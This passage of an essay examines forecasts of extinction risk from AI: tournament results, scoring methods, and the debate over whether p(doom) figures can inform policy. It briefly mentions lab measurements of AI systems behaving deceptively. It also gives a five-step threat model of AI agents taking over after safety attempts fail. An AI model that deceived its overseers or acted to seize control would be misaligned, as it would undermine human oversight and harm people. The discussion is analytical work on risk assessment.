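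Karger and colleagues had also tried the method on public policy. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with strong forecasting records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams could not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Some later research agreed with their ranking. That research gave less support to their view that a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

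Nobody can check how many lives an unadopted policy would have saved, but the forecasts of total deaths could be checked. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Covid-19 study as a case in which the method worked as well as ordinary scoring, but that comparison comes from the June 2021 experiment. The Covid-19 study is evidence that good forecasters can agree closely without talking to each other. It also shows that a group that agrees about policies can be badly wrong about the number of deaths.

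In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who predict opinions well also tend to predict events well, this is a reason to prefer the lower numbers.

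Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just have known each other's opinions.

The method will probably work less well a second time, because anyone who enters a similar tournament now can look up the 0.38% and the 3%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he wanted to give people a reference set of probabilities so that they could say where they disagreed and why. Narayanan and Kapoor call such published medians a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. A forecaster who copies 0.38% and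 adjusts it slightly may well score better than one who thinks the question through again. Forecasts in a new tournament might therefore be closer together even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

### What had happened by 2025

The shorter-term questions can be scored once their outcomes are known. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Those 38 covered biological weapons, nuclear weapons, energy and AI.

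Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

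However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

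Participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
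| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035, but it reached that standard in 2025.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting it to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

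In all of these cases, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about the climate technologies. Perhaps they tended to expect little change in any subject. A single score over all 38 questions hides this difference in accuracy, much as van Fraassen's crude check on calibration lets errors on different questions cancel out. The separate results on AI questions are therefore more useful than the equal overall scores to someone who wants to know about AI.

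### Near-term accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-range forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had been much more or much less worried about extinction than the others, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

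Only the reciprocal scores, which measured how well people knew each other's opinions, favoured the lower estimates of extinction risk. The people with the best records on actual events so far did not give lower probabilities, and this weakens the case for the lower estimates.

Accuracy and long-range opinions could be related even though the correlation between them is near zero. With about 170 people, chance would often produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. The measure of accuracy is also noisy. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to reliably distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones, and 38 of the tournament's questions have resolved. When luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, any connection between skill and opinions about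 extinction will look weaker than it is.

The next large group of answers will come in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and AI experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he does not, the result will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09.

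### Many milestones with one cause

The AI experts gave each of the four AI outcomes in the table a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent evidence, we could multiply these ratios, and the product would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence.

But the results are not independent, because better chips, larger training runs and new methods tend to raise scores on every test at once. Someone who learned in 2022 that AI would do surprisingly well at competition mathematics would also have raised their forecast for exam questions in other subjects. In the extreme case, where all four results follow from a single fact about the pace of progress, they count as one piece of evidence and favour the experts by a factor of perhaps three. The true factor is somewhere between 3 and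 65.

Dependence between outcomes can also make a sensible forecaster look bad. Suppose that in 2022 she gives a 30% chance to rapid progress, in which AI passes forty milestones by 2026, and a 70% chance to slow progress, in which it passes none of them. She should give each milestone a probability of 30%. Yet she can't end up well calibrated, because either all forty will happen or none will. Her Brier score will be 0.49 if progress is rapid and 0.09 if it is slow, so it depends on a single fact that she said was uncertain.

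Real milestones are less closely connected than this. A formula from statistics shows how much partial dependence matters. Suppose that a forecaster's errors on n questions all have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Her average error then varies as much as it would over

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With forty questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 2. Adding more questions hardly helps, since even a thousand questions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth only about five independent ones.

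Nobody knows the right value of r for AI milestones. All four outcomes in the tournament surprised forecasters in the same direction, which could be because r is fairly large or because the forecasters shared a bias against rapid progress. Separating these explanations requires forecasts from more than one period. If people underestimate AI progress in 2022, see the results, and then underestimate it again in 2024 and 2026, a persistent bias becomes more likely than a single unlucky guess.

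Dawid's theorem applies to a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and who therefore expects each new error to be unrelated to the earlier ones. The tournament's participants finished their forecasts in October 2022, before they could learn from any of the results that came in by 2025. Forty forecasts made at once are therefore a much weaker test than forty made one after another, even on the same questions. A panel that answers new questions every few months provides more information about its members than a single large tournament does, as long as its members pay attention to the results.

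### From milestones to catastrophe

Forecasting questions precise enough to score are often narrower than the ones people care about, and they may not measure what their names suggest. Metaculus has a question on whether AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters together gave it a probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecaster could be right about the exams without knowing when AI will be able to run a company or a laboratory.

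Narayanan and Kapoor do think that milestone forecasts are useful. Someone who has correctly predicted when AI will reach several milestones is probably worth listening to about the next one. But a forecast of catastrophe also needs an estimate of what will happen once AI is that capable. For catastrophes that only advanced AI could cause,

chance of catastrophe = chance that advanced AI arrives in time × chance of catastrophe if it does.

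The researcher might have reached her 5% by multiplying a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives in time by a 10% chance that it then causes the harm she is forecasting, or the two chances might have been 10% and 50%. If the results since 2022 persuade her that advanced AI is practically certain to arrive in time, her estimate should rise to about 10% in the first case and about 50% in the second. Even with a perfect record on milestones, she would not know which of these to believe, because no milestone tests her estimate of what advanced AI would do.

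A survey after the tournament shows how much this matters for the disagreement. Participants gave the probability of human extinction from any cause, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The first row below gives their tournament forecasts for comparison.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
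| Extinction by 2100, if world output grows 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If they assume that it arrives, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadruples, while the experts' estimate triples. The experts' estimate is then six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 2 to 5. So even if the superforecasters accepted that they had been wrong about the pace of AI progress, they would still disagree with the experts about what AI would do.

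The two groups' estimates are closer over a longer period. For the period to 2200, the experts' estimate is a little over twice the superforecasters', so some of their disagreement seems to be about how long a disaster would take.

In a follow-up project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions that could settle the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it read, discussed and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. The two sides started roughly 20 percentage points apart, and one of the best short-term questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point when its answer became known.

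The same people's forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median probability that AI would do severe harm, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. This again suggests that the disagreement is partly about timing, though the two questions are not directly comparable because "severe harm" covers much more than extinction.

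Near-term questions don't help more partly because the two sides often give similar answers to them. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 near-term questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that people with the strongest fears about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If two forecasters both give a milestone a probability of 40%, their scores will be equal whether or not it happens. The result might show that both were too cautious about AI progress, but it can't show which was right about extinction.

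## The dispute over AI risk probabilities in policy, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on figures like the researcher's 5%. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and as an aid to private decisions, but object to using the forecasts to justify laws, such as restrictions on releasing AI models that anyone can download.

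### Why a government needs more than a number

People have to obey a law even if they doubt the forecast behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people, and that it should not restrict them because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a law rests on a probability, the forecaster has to provide the explanation. Anyone told that there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ask for the evidence behind AI risk forecasts too.

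A forecaster could answer by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, or by using a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes calculates a two-thirds chance of catching a thief on a stakeout, because he knows that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Scientists combine the two methods for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. So a probability of extinction can have a sound basis even though humans have never gone extinct.

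Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters of AI risk have neither suitable past cases nor a theory to base a probability on. Some people have estimated how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must do about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, and their track records are the only reason for others to trust it.

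### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are much too large. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always announces the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's overestimates.

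F and G differ only when the true probability p is below 0.01. On such a question, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all questions, the gap is

∫ (0.01 − p)² dp, from p = 0 to p = 0.01, which is 0.01³/3, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷.

Luck affects scores far more than this. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If F and G answer different questions, the difference between their scores on one question each has a variance of about 0.08. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected gap must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference, so the number of questions must be about

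1.645² × 0.08/(3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 2 trillion.

This agrees with the essay's figure of a trillion, which was meant only as an order of magnitude. For the logarithmic score, the same method gives about 2 billion, twenty times the essay's figure.

But people who want to compare two forecasters usually give them the same questions. F and G would then announce the same number 99% of the time, and their luck on those questions would cancel exactly. On the remaining questions their scores still differ by chance, but averaged over all questions the variance is only 0.01⁴/3, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. The number needed falls to

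1.645² × (3.3 × 10⁻⁹)/(3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 81,000.

This relies on a normal approximation, which is slightly inaccurate when so few events happen. Treating the rare events as Poisson counts gives about 99,000 questions for the Brier score and 137,000 for the logarithmic score. The trillion was therefore about ten million times too high for forecasters who answer the same questions.

Most of the 99,000 questions aren't even needed, because only about 990 of them have a true probability below 1%. On those, G's forecasts imply about ten events, and about five happen. An assessor could ignore the average scores and check only G's calibration at 1%, which doesn't require F. If G has said 1% about 1,200 times, she should see twelve events if she is calibrated, but will typically see six. If her 1% were right, the chance of six or fewer would be below 5%.

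Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If 300 independent forecasts of 1% were accurate, the chance of seeing no event would be only about 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰), so seeing none is enough to suggest that the forecasts were too high. The table shows how many independent forecasts without an event would be equally strong evidence against other probabilities.

| Probability announced | Forecasts needed, with no event |
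|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.38% | about 790 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

So an assessor can detect a systematic exaggeration of small risks, but not from the total scores of people who answered different questions, most of them about ordinary events.

With the Brier score, F is also 95% likely to be ahead after somewhere between 340 and 1,100 shared questions, but only because usually no rare event has happened by then. Someone who said 0% every time would be even further ahead. The events must also be independent, because by the formula for correlated errors, a correlation of just 0.01 makes 300 forecasts only as informative as about 75 independent ones.

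### Whether comparable questions exist

A forecaster could make 300 forecasts of 1%, and an AI system could make them in a day, but finding 300 independent events that resemble extinction from AI is much harder. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an excellent record of forecasting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Smaller disasters caused by AI are the most promising events for checking the calibration of AI risk forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Philip Tetlock. AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger risks. The systems put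 the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

With enough questions, the project could show whether its forecasts of the smaller losses are calibrated. Extrapolating from those losses to extinction is a very large step, as titotal shows with the example of terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls follow a curve called a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives terrorism a 3-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction in the next fifty years.

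titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The curve fits the data over three powers of ten and has to hold for another seven. Its exponent, which determines how quickly large attacks become rarer, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the fifty years. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

Asteroid scientists can extrapolate because the same physics applies to large and small rocks. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) makes a similar comparison between AI risk and Covid-19. Epidemiologists fed data on hospital admissions and case severity into models, then tested the models against actual deaths. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system behaves deceptively in a laboratory, but they have no tested model that turns such measurements into a probability of extinction.

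So the calculation about F and G exaggerates the difficulty of checking small probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about extinction doesn't depend on that calculation. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of hundreds of smaller AI disasters would lose credibility if none of them happened, but even if she proved well calibrated, she would still need an argument that her record applies to extinction.

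### Reasons to expect errors in either direction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published probabilities to be too high. They argue that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that safety researchers mostly hear from colleagues who share their fears. They also say that a high "p(doom)" (a person's probability of AI catastrophe) has become a sign of commitment in the safety community, and that many forecasters are effective altruists.

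These are good reasons to distrust a survey, but they aren't evidence of how large the risk is. A reader of the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, compared the question with whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Listing people's possible biases could not have settled that, and someone could easily have listed biases in the opposite direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that scoring rules encourage high forecasts. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens, so they think a forecaster who is unsure of her estimate should choose the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. She expects the best score if she announces the average, about 0.5%, which is five times the geometric mean of 0.1%. But the axioms of probability also require her to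 give the event about 0.5% if she accepts those two possibilities, so the scoring rule isn't making her exaggerate. It is still useful for a policymaker to know that nearly all of that number comes from the higher possibility.

titotal describes a different way in which uncertainty can push estimates up. Ed, an imaginary friend who knows little about volcanoes, gives a huge eruption at Yellowstone a 5% chance in the next fifty years. He thinks it would be overconfident to say he was 99% sure that it won't happen. Scientists put the chance at around 1 in 14,000, so Ed's attempt at humility makes him wrong by a factor of 700. Ignorance about an event is no reason to think it fairly likely, and Ed could have started from the rarity of such eruptions.

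Dividing an event into steps can lower the estimate of its probability. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive a series of stages and had a 50% chance at each. According to titotal, Silver's likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

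The same method gave another reader of AI as Normal Technology about a 1% chance that AI takes over. He multiplied probabilities for five steps:

0.95 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.15 ≈ 0.009.

The steps were that AGI is built, that people build powerful agents before it is trivially easy to make them safe, that attempts to make them safe fail, that such agents can take over, and that no well-behaved AI stops them. Raising the last three numbers to 40%, 70% and 30% gives a product of about 5%, the same as the researcher's figure. The reader who brought up the atmosphere objected that there are many companies and many ways for things to go wrong, so small chances for each route could add up to a large total. Neither reader made an arithmetic error, and counting past cases could not show which of them is right.

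### Numbers for events that happen once

Forecasters replied that people will talk about extinction anyway, so they should do so clearly. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), writing as a Metaculus employee, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the word "negligible", and that people understand such words very differently. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant, their answers varied widely.

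Numbers can cause confusion too. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that listeners turn numbers back into vague feelings. But everyone understood what 15% meant and disagreed only about whether it was optimistic. Nobody would have noticed that disagreement if she had said the risk was "fairly low".

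Hickman also argues that numbers let readers follow how opinion changes. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January 2022 and to 70% on 11 February, two days after a news site published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February, so the December forecast could be scored in less than three months. The example shows the value of a forecast that people can revise and then score.

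The blogger Scott Alexander had already made the broader case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Critics often object that nobody knows enough about AI to give a probability. Alexander replies that a probability is not meant to measure how much a person knows. Someone might give heads 50% because they know the coin is fair, or because they suspect it is biased but have no idea which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

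He adds that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that most people reject this figure because they do know relevant things, such as how rarely the world is destroyed. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast reply, objects to the 50%. The objection seems right, because ignorance doesn't determine a single number. If the possibilities were that AI kills everyone, takes control without killing everyone, or does neither, an equally ignorant person would have to give each a third.

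Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. But *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of speakers' arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who held that a probability is valid only if similar events have happened before. That position would also rule out probabilities for the first Moon landing or a large asteroid strike. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more modest claim that existing estimates of AI risk are unreliable and lack a justification.

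They disagree with Alexander about what a good record on other questions proves. His example is Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If the team gives a probability of 17%, he argues, the number has special properties: about 17% of such events happen, and a trader who relies on it will do better than one who picks another number. He says a critic who refuses to call it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. Alexander then gives his own shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, and says that people should treat it like any other. But Samotsvety's number has these properties because of the team's record on questions with known outcomes, and using the same name for Alexander's 20% does not give it those properties.

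Cosmos Institute answers that people can't treat p(doom) as both a rough guide and a serious input to policy. If it is only a rough guide, they should stop multiplying it by the value of future lives. Otherwise, it should meet the standards for policy inputs. In 1662, John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish records to estimate that 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could use the same records to correct him. By contrast, the essay argues that no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% is wrong.

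If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will count heavily against forecasts that doom was nearly certain, but it will barely distinguish between the moderate estimates that are most common in the policy debate. A researcher who put the risk at 5% gave survival a probability of 0.95. That is 95 times the 0.01 given by a colleague who said 99%, but only about 1.4 times the 0.70 given by someone who said 30%.

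### Unreliable numbers on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this. If nobody can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 10%, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that a policy would raise the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander replied that good policies should also help if it is high.

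Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who give high estimates, because such estimates are used to justify limits on freedom. They treat possible underestimation as outside the scope of their essay. This rule may be sensible for making laws, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate. Nor does it support their separate claim that restrictions would increase the risk, whose defence they left for a later essay.

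The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes a similar position. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. But if the spread of predictions shows that forecasters are clueless, it is a reason to distrust the low figures too.

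A further comment at AI as Normal Technology argues that even a perfectly accurate probability would not show policymakers how much a policy would change the risk, which is what they need to know. If astronomers were sure they could deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction from an asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Scientists can calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody did anything, but it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

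Two people who both put the risk at 5% have very different views of the danger if one assumes strict regulation and the other assumes none. A reader of Hanania pointed out, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or curb the technology. It would be a mistake to cite their low figures as a reason not to regulate. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving one probability for the case where a law passes and another for the case where it doesn't, although only the forecast for the case that occurs can be scored.

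Even an accurate forecast may be about the wrong thing. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped the company.

### Checks that need no outcome

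A forecaster's probabilities can be checked for consistency with each other without waiting until 2100. Hickman, for example, imagines a sceptic who assigns a one-in-a-million chance to extinction from AI and a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, Hickman supposes, the sceptic might raise the probability of extinction to one in a thousand.

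Those three numbers are incoherent. They imply that the chance of an attack followed by extinction is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's probability of extinction from AI by any route. Given her other two numbers, her probability of extinction after an attack could be at most one in 10,000. Her three numbers therefore also fail van Fraassen's test. Hickman contrasts the sceptic with a person who gives extinction a probability of 10% and the attack 80%, and who would raise the probability of extinction to 10.2% after an attack. That person's numbers pass the same check.

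Changing the wording of a question is another way to check the answers. In the public survey mentioned earlier, the median answers as percentages were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead, after giving examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, the medians were 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively. Both versions are coherent in that the figure for AI is lower than the figure for any cause. But the medians for extinction from any cause differ between the versions by a factor of 750,000, and titotal points out that at least one set of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

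Asking the same person both ways would immediately reveal this kind of inconsistency, but not which answer was better or how much of the change came from the format rather than the lightning. A policymaker could still reasonably refuse to use numbers from anyone who fails such checks, because a forecaster whose answer depends on the wording probably has no stable opinion. But passing is easy for someone who does the arithmetic, and even the colleague who gives extinction 99% could pass every check.

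### Ranges instead of single numbers

A p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty when used in a laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If so, a range would express that uncertainty better. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, each of them coherent, instead of a single one. In de Finetti's terms, someone whose range for an event is 1% to 25% would pay less than $1 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and would sell one for more than $25. She would do neither at prices in between. She still avoids a Dutch book without having to name a price at which she would both buy and sell.

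A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that costs 1,000 units. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the rule saves 200p units on average, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5%. Hanania reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. The rule is worthwhile at all three figures, so a person who accepts that range doesn't need to choose between them. One response to Hanania was that policy should be very similar whether the probability is 2% or 17%.

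But the tournament's median estimates for extinction were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The rule is worthwhile at the second figure but not at the first, so the range between them doesn't determine whether she should adopt it. She also needs a principle for acting on a range. She could be cautious and act on the upper end, or she could follow the burden-of-proof argument and act only if even the lower end justifies it. Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is about which principle to use, and no track record could settle that.

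Narayanan and Kapoor resist the cautious rule because, with stakes this high, even a small probability would justify drastic measures. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 80 million lives. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The comparison fits people who count every possible future life, or who argue from extremely small probabilities, better than it fits the researcher's 5%. A reader of AI as Normal Technology observed that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have even a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking.

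Choosing the ends of the range takes as much judgment as choosing one number. A range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong but gives no reason to prefer one policy over another, the conflict between truth and informativeness that van Fraassen noticed. Survey quartiles are also a poor substitute for the range that the evidence permits, because everyone surveyed could share a mistake. Another of the newsletter's readers suggested the more disciplined approach of writing down a probability distribution for every assumption and seeing which one affects the answer most. In the five-step calculation above, for example, the 15% chance that no other AI prevents a takeover matters far more than the 95% chance that AGI is built, because the first could easily be tripled and the second can hardly rise.

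*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Applying such a threshold still requires an estimate of the risk, but the estimate only needs to be clearly above or below the threshold. A comment on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends going further and looking for decisions that are robust under deep uncertainty. For AI, this might favour inexpensive measures that governments can reverse, and funding for research that would narrow the range of risk estimates.

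Narayanan and Kapoor have also moved in this direction. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. It gives no probabilities but offers predictions that could show whether AI is developing like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of that essay's claims, including that policymakers can put "speculative" risks into a separate category.

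### The same numbers in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The post attracted wide attention. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected other figures, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling any such number "a wild guess". Hinton has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%.

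The figures cover different outcomes and different periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, says that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Hubinger's figure was for all humans dying within ten years, whereas many of the surveys cover the period to 2100 and also count a loss of control that people survive.

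By early October, Narayanan and Kapoor had republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They want policymakers to understand that these numbers, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated model or method. They don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead anyone, and they don't expect safety advocates to stop using probabilities. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, and he considers that work extremely valuable.
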